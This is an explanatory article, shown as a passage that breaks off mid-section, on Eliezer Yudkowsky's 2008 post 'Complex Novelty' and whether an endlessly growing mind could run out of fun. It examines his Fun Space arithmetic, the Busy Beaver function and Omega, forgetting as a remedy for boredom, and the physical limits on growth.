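# "Complex Novelty": Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an endless life runs out of fun

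## Why does Yudkowsky think a growing mind will not run out of fun?

*Complex Novelty* is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, about whether someone who lived for an extremely long time would run out of things worth doing. He published it on 20 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog, and it is now on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of his writing there. The post belongs to Fun Theory, a series he wrote between December 2008 and January 2009 on what a very long and very good life would contain. In the series, "fun" covers whatever makes an activity worth a mind's time. Opponents of life extension often say that immortals would be bored, and the series tries to answer them in detail. In this post, Yudkowsky argues that learning uses up fun, but that a mind that keeps learning and growing gains new things to learn faster than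 it can use them up.

### Peer and the table legs

The post opens with a scene from *Permutation City*, a 1994 science fiction novel by Greg Egan. Some of the novel's characters are scanned human minds that run as software. One of them, Peer, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He feels this way because he has an "exoself", a program outside his mind that edits it and occasionally gives him a new vocation. Carving table legs is currently a terminal value for him, which means that he wants to do it for its own sake. Earlier, he spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness. He then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and after that he read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved new results in group theory.

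Yudkowsky finds the passage "utterly horrifying", and he objects partly to where the pleasure comes from. If Peer can rewrite himself to love carving, he might as well rewrite himself to love tic-tac-toe, and that is close to wireheading, which means producing pleasure by direct stimulation or self-modification, without the activity that normally produces it. But most of the post is about the lack of anything new to learn. The 162,329th table leg is a new object, but it teaches Peer nothing that the earlier ones had not. It therefore lacks complex novelty, Yudkowsky's term for novelty that teaches something the mind's earlier learning does not already cover. He reads Peer's career as that of a mind that has done some mathematics, some opera and the problem of consciousness, and then found nothing better left to do than carpentry.

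Several readers thought Yudkowsky had misread the novel. One commenter thought the exoself picked tasks at random, so the table legs only happened to follow a run of harder pursuits. The passage says only that new vocations arrive at random *intervals*, but the commenter's reading is a natural one, and if it is right, Peer has not exhausted anything. Another commenter, who posted under the character's name, went further and defended choosing at random. This commenter argued that Peer believes he has unlimited time and that an experience is worthless if somebody has already had exactly the same one. For someone with those beliefs, hopping at random among everything remotely enjoyable will eventually cover all the fun his hardware can support.

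The literary scholar Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, gives some support to these readers without discussing the table legs. Farnell reads Peer's story as being about identity. Peer rewrites himself so often that he becomes a string of different people who share very little memory, and he finally gives up the idea that there is one real Peer. So Yudkowsky is probably wrong about why Peer is carving, but his question still matters, because the passage would be just as worrying if somebody really had run out of better things to do.

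### How learning uses up fun and also makes more of it

Yudkowsky uses "Fun Space" to mean the set of all problems and activities that are worth doing for a given mind and neither trivial nor impossible for it. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) turns this idea into a function that takes a mind and a piece of information and returns true or false. It returns true if the mind can efficiently turn the information into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys the processing regardless ("process fun"). For most people, washing the dishes returns false. Peer at his lathe has process fun but no novelty fun, which is the kind Yudkowsky is trying to show will last.

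His main example is the Rubik's Cube. Somebody who has never seen anything like it and solves it without help has to discover several general ideas. One is the operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and has few side effects on the rest. Another is parity, which explains why some arrangements can't be reached. For example, no series of turns can swap just two pieces and leave everything else in place. As a child, Yudkowsky struggled with a Cube for months before a library book helped him discover that somebody had taken it apart and reassembled it in an impossible position. Ideas like parity are deep insights, meaning that each makes many later problems easier.

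Insights that apply to many problems also use up fun. The second scrambled Cube may still be a pleasant challenge, but the solver can't discover parity for the first time again. There is less to learn from a 4×4×4 Cube than there was from the first one. Yudkowsky has not tried to master a four-dimensional version, but he thinks it unlikely to contain anything as basic as parity. A mind that generalises well will suffer more from this than one that generalises badly, since it sees sooner that a whole class of problems is the same problem. Chimpanzees can stay busy for a lifetime with tasks that would bore a human. This half of the argument would imply that intelligence is bad for fun, and Yudkowsky jokes that Peer's best move is to become so stupid that every table leg is an exciting new challenge.

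The other half starts from the same chimpanzee, which cannot have fun with the Cube's problems at all. Yudkowsky would bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve a Cube, let alone understand parity. Humans also seem to him to have more ways of having fun than chimpanzees do, by a larger margin than the difference in brain size would suggest.

Yudkowsky places fun on the border between trivial problems and impossible ones, including those so hard that a mind can't learn much even from failing at them. The border moves as the mind learns. Some problems become too easy to be fun, while others that used to be hopeless become merely very difficult. Inventing group theory, for instance, is easier for someone who has already solved a Rubik's Cube. Even a fixed-level mind, one whose size and design never change, can learn in this way. Yudkowsky thinks a bigger or better-designed brain moves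 the border further than learning alone does, because some insights are beyond any brain below a certain size and quality.

Some commenters on the post did not accept that fun is a matter of insight. One asked whether paradise for a professional golfer would be an ever longer course, with small holes at astronomical distances. Another knew a mathematics professor who had made a great many bows and still enjoyed making them. A third argued that a craftsman who seeks perfection could work on table legs alone forever. But a game designer reported that people in the trade do think of fun as learning new skills. Yudkowsky had already addressed the commenters' objection in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), where he first used the Cube, the apes and the table legs. He claims there only that solving complex new problems is one kind of fun. If that kind is inexhaustible, it does not matter for his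 purpose whether there are others.

### What the numbers assume

Yudkowsky's post includes a small calculation in which N is the level of a mind. He does not say what N measures, but the figures make sense if it is the number of binary digits the mind can use to describe a problem. The mind can then represent 2^N problems, because there are 2^N strings of N binary digits. Most of these problems are trivial, hopeless or near-duplicates, so suppose that only N² are fun, a rate of growth that Yudkowsky calls "ridiculously tiny". Suppose also that a mind does 50 problems at each level before moving up.

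| Level N | Problems the mind can represent (2^N) | Fun problems (N²) | Share of the fun used by doing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 12.5% |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

At level 10, about a tenth of the problems the mind can represent are fun. At level 100, only about one in 10^26 is fun, but there are a hundred times as many fun problems. A mind that stays at level 10 will eventually finish its 100 fun problems and have none left. If it keeps moving up instead, it will leave nearly all of each level's fun problems undone, and more of them at every stage. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a little sad, since he likes to kill every monster in a computer game before going on.

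Yudkowsky assumes N² growth without deriving it, to show how slow the growth could be and still support his conclusion. It could be even slower: if every level offered exactly 100 new problems, a mind that did 50 and moved up would never run out. This works as long as there is always a next level and the mind's earlier lessons have not already spoiled most of the problems there.

Fun Space could still grow too slowly, however. In 2002 Yudkowsky was worried about people who thought that each small addition to Fun Space would take an exponential increase in intelligence. If every doubling of N added one fun problem, a mind at level 1,024 would have ten problems and a mind at about level one million would have twenty. A mind could still find new fun by growing, but it would have to become about a thousand times larger to get ten more problems. The arithmetic in the 2008 post does not rule this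 out. Yudkowsky relies instead on the comparison with apes.

He relied more heavily on that comparison in the earlier essay, *Singularity Fun Theory*. There he wrote that the step from ape to human seems to show Fun Space growing exponentially with each linear increase in intelligence, though he added that he did not have the mathematics to demonstrate it. By 2008 he no longer committed himself to exponential growth. He said that Fun Space must be smaller than the exponentially growing space of problems a brain can represent, but that it seems to grow faster than linearly with brain size, and that N² would be plenty. This position is better because it needs much less evidence to support it, but the evidence has not improved and the mathematics is still missing.

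### One comparison between two species

Comparing chimpanzees with humans gives only two data points, too few to establish a trend. Even if chimpanzees have a small Fun Space and humans a large one, the Fun Space of a smarter mind could be far larger, slightly larger, or no larger. Nobody has counted either space, so even the two points are impressions. Yudkowsky acknowledges this uncertainty when he introduces the comparison with "I could be wrong here".

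In *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* (2011), the LessWrong user XiXiDu asked why the leap from chimpanzee to human should be treated as the rule and not as an outlier, since echolocation and eyes seem to have evolved gradually. One commenter suggested that the leap may have been a single transition from narrow to general intelligence, which would happen only once and would not be evidence about what lies above humans. Another replied that it would be a strange coincidence if the highest possible level of general intelligence were exactly the level primates needed to build an agricultural civilisation. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humans are at the top, but it doesn't show how much more fun the next level would offer.

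Another commenter thought that humans are not so much smarter than chimpanzees, and that most of the gap comes from language and the cultural tools people have built with it. Similarly, Ziesche and Yampolskiy observe that people today can reach much more of Fun Space than people in the Stone Age could, largely because technology has opened up new experiences and freed time for them. Human brains have not grown to match. If they are right, human history is better evidence for the part of Yudkowsky's argument about learning than for the part about larger brains, and it is odd that he makes so little of it.

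### When many problems share one lesson

N² is the number of problems, but Yudkowsky thinks a problem is only worth doing if its lesson is new. He recognizes this distinction in one passage, where he imagines reducing everything people have ever learned, told, played or plotted to one example of each lesson. He does not estimate how many lessons would be left.

Suppose that at level N a single lesson covers N different problems. Then N² problems contain only N lessons, which is 10 at level 10 and 100 at level 100, so the number of lessons still grows, but more slowly. If a single lesson instead covers N² problems, there is only one lesson at each level. This case is plausible because a smarter mind is better at covering more problems with one idea. A commenter under *Complex Novelty* took it to its limit, arguing that a mind that sorts problems into classes will eventually notice that all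 the classes belong to the class of problems, and will then find problem number 162,329 as dull as table leg number 162,329.

Yudkowsky had already raised this worry in 2002, and he answered then that boredom is relative to a mind's level. A superhuman mind would see the four-dimensional Cube as already solved, but it would have problems of its own that were as new to it as the Cube was to a human child. He may be right, but the answer works only if harder problems keep containing lessons that easier ones do not, which was the point in doubt. He tries to improve on this answer in the 2008 post, where he considers the possibility that there are only so many insights as deep as parity, and that a mind that had collected them all would be left with discovering facts like 845 times 109 is 92,105. He argues against this possibility using the Busy Beaver function, a fast-growing function from the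 theory of computation, but describes the argument as suggestive and not conclusive.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy found the same gap in their formal treatment. They assume that there are infinitely many possible minds and infinitely many possible pieces of information, so their table of true and false entries is infinite in both directions. They could not prove that infinitely many entries are "true", either in the whole table or in the row for any human mind, so an infinite supply of problems might still provide only a finite amount of fun.

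### Is there a ceiling on understanding?

The argument so far assumes that there is always a next level. Yudkowsky says in passing that humans are not the most capable minds possible and that he does not think there should be any maximum, but he sets the subject aside as too deep for the post. He adds that Egan seems to believe instead that humans can understand anything understandable, which he thinks explains a lot about Egan's fiction.

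Yudkowsky described Egan's view roughly accurately. In an extract published in Blackford (2009), *Interview with Greg Egan*, Egan says that humans have "already crossed a threshold" that makes them the equals of any other being capable of abstract reasoning. He bases this on Turing completeness. Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can be programmed to carry out any calculation that any other computer can. His 1988 Amiga could therefore do everything his 2008 iMac does, except respond to events in real time, if he were willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and know more, but humans with enough patience "and a very large notebook" could understand whatever they had to say. In another part of the interview, published in Blackford (2010), *Aurealis interview 2009*, Egan says that advanced science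 is mostly the fairly simple manipulation of unfamiliar ideas. He told Conyers (2009), in *Virtual Worlds and Imagined Futures*, that he dislikes the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become incomprehensible to us.

The usual reply is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. One commenter under XiXiDu's post had little doubt that a chimpanzee with infinite time and paper could be trained to simulate a human brain, but thought this would do nothing to close the gap between chimpanzee and human. A reader of Blackford's extract added that to understand a complicated relationship, a mind has to hold enough of its parts in working memory at once, and a notebook does not help with that. In Yudkowsky's own 2002 essay, a woman called Carol performs by hand the operations of a machine that is running a superintelligence. The superintelligence is having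 a wonderful time, but Carol is bored because she sees only one repetitive step after another. As far as fun is concerned, this seems decisive against an argument from Turing completeness alone. Egan could still be right that humans can understand anything, but he would need a further argument about understanding, which the comparison between the Amiga and the iMac does not provide.

Even if Egan is right, it is hard to see why people would end up making table legs. A person who can understand anything, given a large enough notebook, can choose from every comprehensible problem. The notebook can also keep getting larger, so in the arithmetic above this person counts as a growing mind whose growth happens on paper. One LessWrong reader described the universe of Egan's novels as having no "up" from the human level but infinitely many directions "sideways", and those may be enough to keep someone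 busy. The disagreement therefore matters less to the main conclusion than Yudkowsky implies, though it does affect whether people would have to change their brains to keep having fun.

A ceiling on N would seriously weaken Yudkowsky's argument. If no mind, with or without a notebook, could get past level 100, a growing mind that reached that level would become a fixed-level mind with 10,000 fun problems left. At 50 problems a century, it would finish them in 20,000 years. Physics or the limits of memory might impose such a ceiling, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue in the post that they don't.

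## Does the Busy Beaver function show that deep insights never end?

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky gives two replies to the worry that there are only so many insights as deep as parity. His first is that any list of the deep insights known today will be finite, but that this is no reason to think the list is complete. One commenter doubted that entirely new classes of problem were left to discover, and guessed that novelty of that kind might last a couple of million years, or perhaps only a couple of thousand. The same commenter later wavered, because a brain with new modules might be able to tackle new classes. Yudkowsky's second reply is an argument from the Busy Beaver function, though he warns that arguments in this style are "dangerous tools to employ in debate".

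### The longest-running machine that stops

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. Some instructions tell the machine to halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked which machine runs longest, among all n-state machines that eventually halt when started on a tape of zeros. The nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the number of steps that machine takes.

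There are only finitely many n-state machines, so BB(n) is always a definite number. But no program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program solves it. To find out whether an n-state machine halts, you would compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it hadn't stopped by then, it never would. The same method works for programs that take an input, since a slightly larger machine can write the input on the blank tape before running the program. An upper bound on BB(n) would work as well as the exact value, so no program can compute one for every n either.

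A searcher with unlimited time could still find the champion. Suppose she runs all the n-state machines side by side, one step each at a time, and records the last one to halt. Once each machine still running has run BB(n) steps, the machine she has recorded is the champion, and her record will never change. But she doesn't know that she has reached that point, because other machines are still running and, as far as she knows, one of them might halt later.

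Given infinite time, the searcher would eventually hold the right champion for every n. Yudkowsky takes the enormous growth of BB(n) as a sign that each new machine shows "a new and interesting kind of behavior". The champions would then be something like an infinite series of deep insights that no mind could derive from the earlier ones or from any general rule it could learn.

### The known values

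If people can prove that every machine still running will run forever, they know the champion for certain. In 2008 Yudkowsky listed four values settled this way (1, 6, 21 and 107) and gave 47,176,870 as the believed value of BB(5). Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines and is written in Coq, a language that lets a computer check every step.

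The exact value of BB(6) is still unknown. The lower bound in Yudkowsky's post, about 2.5 × 10^2,879, has enough digits to fill a sheet of paper. A contributor known only as mxdys proved the current bound, 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, in June 2025, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed it as the record in autumn 2026. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The bound is evaluated from right to left. The value of a tower of eight tens is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second tower is the height of a third.

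Even a much better search program would not be enough to find BB(6), because that requires knowing whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever halts. The answer depends on a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8. Each number is multiplied by one and a half and any fraction is dropped, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. A counter starts at zero, goes up by 2 for every even number and goes down by 1 for every odd one. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which means that there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

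If odd and even numbers came up at random, like coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* describes a simulation of 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, which left the counter above 2^37. A counter driven by coin tosses would have less than one chance in 10^28,000,000,000 of falling from there to −1, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But the numbers come from a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that a long enough run of odd numbers will never occur.

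The puzzle resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In both cases, a very simple rule that depends on whether a number is odd or even produces a sequence whose long-run behavior mathematicians can't predict. Nobody can establish BB(6) without determining whether Antihydra halts, because if it does, it may well be the champion.

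AI does a growing share of this work. The number of six-state machines not known either to halt or to run forever, counting equivalent machines as one, fell from 1,326 at the end of 2025 to 608 on 30 October 2026. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), AI solvers were a large factor in September's progress. In July, one contributor used Anthropic's Claude to translate most of the BB(5) proof into Lean, another proof-checking language, and BusyBeaverWiki lists the translation as finished eleven days later. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system that records a machine's steps, guesses the arithmetic behind them, tests the guess on unusual starting positions and then proves it in Lean. The system found exact rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. The rules are all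 Collatz-like, and nobody yet knows whether the machines halt.

### Does each champion teach something new?

The Busy Beaver function's fast growth does not by itself show that each champion behaves in a new way, and the record machines found so far are mixed evidence. Pascal Michel (2009), in *The Busy Beaver Competition*, called the sameness of their behaviour "striking". Most of them follow rules of a single form, in which the remainder after a division selects one of a few simple formulas. For example, the five-state champion's 47 million steps reduce to a rule that turns 3k into 5k + 6, turns 3k + 1 into 5k + 9, and halts at 3k + 2. Starting from 0, the rule gives 6, 16, 34, 64 and, after fourteen moves, 12,284, which has the form 3k + 2, so the machine halts. This is lovely to discover, but somebody who has seen it will find many other record holders familiar, just as somebody who has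 solved one Rubik's Cube will find the second familiar.

The BB(5) proof also offers a rare chance to compare the number of problems with the number of lessons. General-purpose methods dealt with all but 13 of the 181 million machines, and a single technique could handle more than 99.87% of those that do not simply loop. The remaining 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. So there were new lessons to find, but extremely few compared with the number of machines.

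No one lesson covers all the Collatz-like machines, though. Dos Santos and colleagues cite John Conway's 1972 proof that, for a broad family of Collatz-like rules, no program can always tell whether a given starting number ever leads to 1. New mechanisms also turn up from time to time. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* reports that in 2025 Katelyn Doucette, an undergraduate, found a six-state machine with the second-longest run then known. It worked quite differently from the record holder, and its discovery set off the search that soon broke the record.

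### What a fixed set of axioms cannot settle

Yudkowsky could have made a better argument from logic than from the function's growth. If a set of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, it can prove the value of BB(n) for only finitely many n.

To see why, imagine a Turing machine with k states that works through every proof from the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms proved the value of BB(k), they would also prove that this machine never halts, because one could run it for BB(k) steps and check that it was still going. They would therefore prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent axioms of this kind. The axioms can't prove the value of BB for any larger number of states either, because the same argument works after adding idle states to the machine.

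For ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory on which most mathematics rests, k is at most 230. On 5 September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the Mathstodon network, reported that the smallest known machine had 549 states. Later that month another user reduced this to 256 with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by 20 October theHigherGeometer was linking to a machine with 230. The true limit may be far lower. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025) wondered whether ZFC might already fail at n = 7, 8 or 9.

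Mathematicians who want more Busy Beaver values than ZFC can prove will never stop needing new axioms. They can't automate the choice of axioms either, because any set of axioms that a program could list would also fail to determine the value at some n. This is very close to what Yudkowsky wanted, because no learnable summary covers everything.

The Busy Beaver function does not give a new insight at every n. Nobody needed new axioms to find BB(1) through BB(5), and one powerful axiom might settle many values at once. A new axiom also need not contain any insight. An axiom that simply stated the correct value of BB(230) would be true and would settle the question, but it would explain nothing. One could also keep adding an axiom that says all the previous axioms are consistent. Each addition would prove something that was unprovable before, but the hundredth would be boring.

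### Endless facts with nothing to learn from them

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, that shows how little we may learn from irreducible facts. Omega is the probability that a program generated by coin tosses will halt. Anyone who knew its first n binary digits could, in principle, find out which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run every program in parallel until the combined probability of those that had halted reached the value given by those digits. Any program of up to n bits still running would never halt. But no program much shorter than n bits can print those digits, and a consistent set of axioms of the kind described above can determine only finitely many of Omega's digits.

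So the digits of Omega are an infinite series of truths that do not reduce to their predecessors or to any summary, which is how Yudkowsky describes deep insights. They also look like coin tosses. Learning that the thousandth digit is a 1 would not help you predict the next digit, and there would be no reason behind the 1 to understand.

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which separates Omega from more promising cases. It is roughly the time a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest description is more or less the string itself, which takes almost no time to copy out. A deep object has a short description but takes a very long time to compute from it. Omega is random and therefore shallow. The complete list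 of which programs halt holds the same information, spread over exponentially more digits, but is deep.

This makes Busy Beaver machines a better example for Yudkowsky than Omega would have been, because the question of which machines halt is deep in Bennett's sense. But depth measures computing time, and a long computation can be dull. In Yudkowsky's 2002 essay, a woman named Carol is bored as she works through the very long computation of running a superintelligence by hand.

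A commenter under *Complex Novelty* objected more simply, not seeing why solving "the n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" was any better than lathing the nth table leg. Another asked what use there was in solving BB(254), a value now known to be beyond what ZFC can prove. The first commenter is probably right about problems chosen at random. But work on a problem that looks arbitrary sometimes produces new mathematics. In November 2026, somebody used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer quotes, the accompanying proof included the new result that a close relative of New Foundations can reproduce the whole theory in translation. Some people also enjoy the search itself. Racheline, the contributor who worked out Antihydra's rules, told Quanta Magazine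 that "there will always be something new to do."

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He grants that a reader might not want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines, and replies that novelty is only one part of fun. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive, which is fair. Mathematics will provably never run out of questions that existing axioms can't answer, but the belief that the answers will keep being deep is based on how mathematics has gone so far.

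### Having the answers without being able to use them

Later in Fun Theory, Yudkowsky imagined a memory card that listed the first 10,000 Busy Beaver champions. The list would fit in less than 200 megabytes in a simple encoding. He said he might not agree with a mathematician who valued the card above everything else in the observable universe, but he would see the point.

The card could help settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false. The card's owner could run this machine alongside the 25-state champion. If the champion stopped and the Goldbach machine was still going, the conjecture would be true. But the owner would have to wait for the champion to stop. A commenter guessed that a computer made from the entire observable universe might be able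 to run champions of up to about seven states, but the bound on BB(6) now shows that even six would take far too long, at least step by step. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind would need unlimited computing power to reach all the fun on the card.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy's true-or-false function allows for this, because it counts information as fun only for a mind that can efficiently turn it into knowledge. For any mind with limited computing power, it would therefore return false for nearly everything on the card. Their example of process fun without novelty is Euler, who knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes but could still enjoy finding a different one.

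Their test for novelty is weak, though. It requires only that the mind has not already turned that particular string of information into knowledge. The next digit of Omega would pass, and so would the product of 845 and 109. Taken literally, the definition means that any mind that can keep absorbing new strings has infinite fun. Ziesche and Yampolskiy don't draw that conclusion, because they recognize that many new things bore people. They admit that they cannot prove Fun Space infinite, and they think it almost certain that at least some humans can reach only a finite amount of fun. A proof would need a way to tell which new strings teach a mind something, and neither their function nor the Busy Beaver argument provides one.

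## Could one person live long enough to test the argument?

Even if there are always new lessons to learn, a mind that stays at a fixed level will eventually run out of room to store them.

### A mind with a fixed number of bits

Suppose B bits are enough to describe everything about a mind at any moment, including its memories. The mind then has at most 2^B possible states. If it lives for more than 2^B moments, it must repeat a state, and if it lives forever, it must return to at least one state infinitely often. The second time will feel exactly like the first, because any memory of the first would make the two states different. If the mind follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, it will loop forever once it repeats a state.

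Running out of new mental states is a very distant problem. One gigabyte of memory has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible states, and at a trillion states per second, the number of seconds needed to go through them all would have only twelve fewer zeros. A growing mind could avoid exact repeats by adding a single bit each time its age doubled. Even at a trillion moments a second, a 400-bit clock could make every moment of the next 10^100 years different. But a running clock wouldn't give a mind that carves table legs anything new to learn, and new lessons will run out long before new states do.

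An exchange in the comments on *Complex Novelty* shows how a mind of fixed size stops learning. One commenter argued that even a repeated experience can keep teaching you something if it is noisy and has a hidden cause you are still unsure about. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The chance of heads is 75% on the first toss, 83% after one head, and higher after each further head. Another commenter replied that a mind with a finite number of bits for storing the probability will eventually run out of them. After 1,100 heads in a row, the chance that the coin is fair is about one in 10^331, which is too small for the standard 64-bit number format. A mind using that format would round it to zero and learn nothing from the next head.

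If a mind learns the same amount each year and discards nothing, its memory must grow linearly. Yudkowsky suspects that this sets a minimum speed for becoming smarter, because the mind has to integrate "the loot of your adventures" without being overwhelmed by unconnected memories.

### Forgetting as a remedy

A mind that can't grow could make room by forgetting. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel illustrates this with the ornamental carp in a story by Neil Gaiman, which supposedly remember only the last thirty seconds. Their pool surprises them every time they swim around it, and they greet a fish they have known for a hundred years as a stranger. Schwitzgebel thinks anybody who imagines living forever as a human is already imagining something similar, because eighty billion neurons can hold only so much. An immortal human would eventually forget almost everything and could then enjoy it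 as if it were new. He thinks they would still be the same person if they kept their personality and some core memories.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a similar reply to the worry that immortals would be bored, which is that immortals could "recycle" their old desires. One reader of *Complex Novelty* planned to do this on purpose. This reader wrote that exhausting Fun Space would be no worry, because one could remove some memories and enter a simulation of the twenty-first century, which would be as exciting as life is now. Another reader, who enjoyed art and stories more than learning, wondered why people shouldn't forget some things and learn more slowly, so that they could finish one level before moving to the next.

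Forgetting suits pleasures that don't build toward anything, such as tasting chocolate, much better than it suits projects that need progress. One of Schwitzgebel's commenters imagined someone committed to counting to infinity who forgets at 30 and starts again. Each attempt might be enjoyable, but the count would never pass 30. Learning has the same problem. Someone who discovers parity, forgets it and discovers it again has enjoyed the discovery twice but knows no more than after the first time. The second discovery arguably still counts as complex novelty, since nothing left in the mind covers the lesson. Yudkowsky would dislike the lack of lasting change, because he complains about Peer that "a mind that changes so little in life's course is scarcely experiencing time."

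The philosopher August Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, adds that human memory is selective, and that the pursuits a person loved most may be the hardest to forget. Gorman also asks the reader to imagine a therapist whose only treatment for a joyless life is a pill that erases part of the patient's memory, so that the patient can enjoy the same things again. Someone who finds this disturbing may also find it futile to take up chess again, knowing that they once got everything they could out of it. A stronger pill could erase the knowledge that anything is missing, but it might break the person's psychological history so badly that the one enjoying chess would be a different person.

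### How long the atoms would last

Growth also has a limit, and Yudkowsky calculated one in *Continuous Improvement*, a Fun Theory post from 11 January 2009. He asks whether someone could improve their life quickly enough to stay ahead of the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to whatever makes their lives better. For the calculation, he assumes that the value of a life grows no faster than the cube of the brain's size, and that the person wants a 2% improvement every year.

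If value has to grow 2% a year, brain size has to be multiplied each year by the cube root of 1.02, or about 1.0066. At that rate the brain becomes ten times larger in 349 years, which Yudkowsky rounds to 350. He takes the observable universe to contain about 10^80 atoms. Growing from one atom to 10^80 takes eighty tenfold steps, or about 28,000 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but it starts with a brain made of one atom. A human brain has roughly 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases and about 19,000 years. Even that is too long if these are calendar years, because a person who set out today could travel at most 19,000 light-years in that time, which covers only part of one galaxy. Yudkowsky means subjective years, so a mind that ran slowly might have time to collect the rest of the atoms. A LessWrong summary of the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement*, gives the lifespan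 as "mere millennia", even for someone who can draw on the resources of a galaxy.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that a person immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If the risk stayed the same every year, only about 4% of such people would reach 19,000. Software minds with backup copies could presumably live longer.

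The lifespan also depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how long a human brain would take to grow to 10^80 atoms under different assumptions.

| Value grows as | Improvement wanted each year | Years until the atoms run out |
|---|---|---|
| the square of brain size | 2% | 12,600 |
| the cube of brain size | 2% | 18,800 |
| the cube of brain size | 1% | 37,500 |
| the cube of brain size | 0.1% | 373,000 |
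| the tenth power of brain size | 2% | 62,800 |

*Complex Novelty* treated N² growth as enough, but here no fixed power is enough, because a steady percentage gain in value always requires a steady percentage gain in size. The result would be different if value grew exponentially with brain size, as Yudkowsky had suggested for Fun Space in 2002. Value would then double with each fixed addition to the brain, so the person could gain 2% a year while growing only linearly. The missing mathematics about Fun Space therefore determines whether the person could live for some thousands of years or for almost as long as the universe.

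People may not need a percentage improvement at all. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why they might. One is Weber's law, a finding from psychology that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is a large enough fraction of what was there before. The other is that larger brains may lay down larger memories, which then need still larger brains to hold them. But a commenter distinguished boredom, which is getting tired of reading the same book every day, from habituation, which is getting a new book every day and no longer being thrilled about it. *Complex Novelty* offers new books without a guarantee that each will be 2% better than the last, and many people would be happy to keep reading them.

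Yudkowsky agrees that the limit is far less severe for people who can accept linear growth. They could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, and could even have children. If the size of each mind and the number of minds both grow linearly, their total size grows as the square of time. He thought physics would allow growth as fast as the cube of time, since a civilisation expanding at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows at that rate.

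Another commenter objected that volume is the wrong measure. As physicists currently understand general relativity, the most information a sphere can hold is proportional to its surface area, and trying to pack in more eventually creates a black hole. The limit would then grow only as the square of time. A linearly growing population of linearly growing minds could still fit within it, but faster total growth would eventually exceed it.

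None of this gives anyone an endless life. Yudkowsky hopes for what he calls "emortality", never dying at all, but admits that the known laws of physics forbid it on several grounds. He finds "a shred of reasonable hope" in the possibility that those laws are badly incomplete. Later civilisations have done things that earlier ones called impossible, and he expects this to happen again. But he warns that nobody can count on getting around any particular law.

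### Would the person still want to go on?

Philosophers have mostly discussed endless life in response to Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, known by various names with the initials EM, whose father gave her an elixir of life. By Williams's count, she has been aged 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

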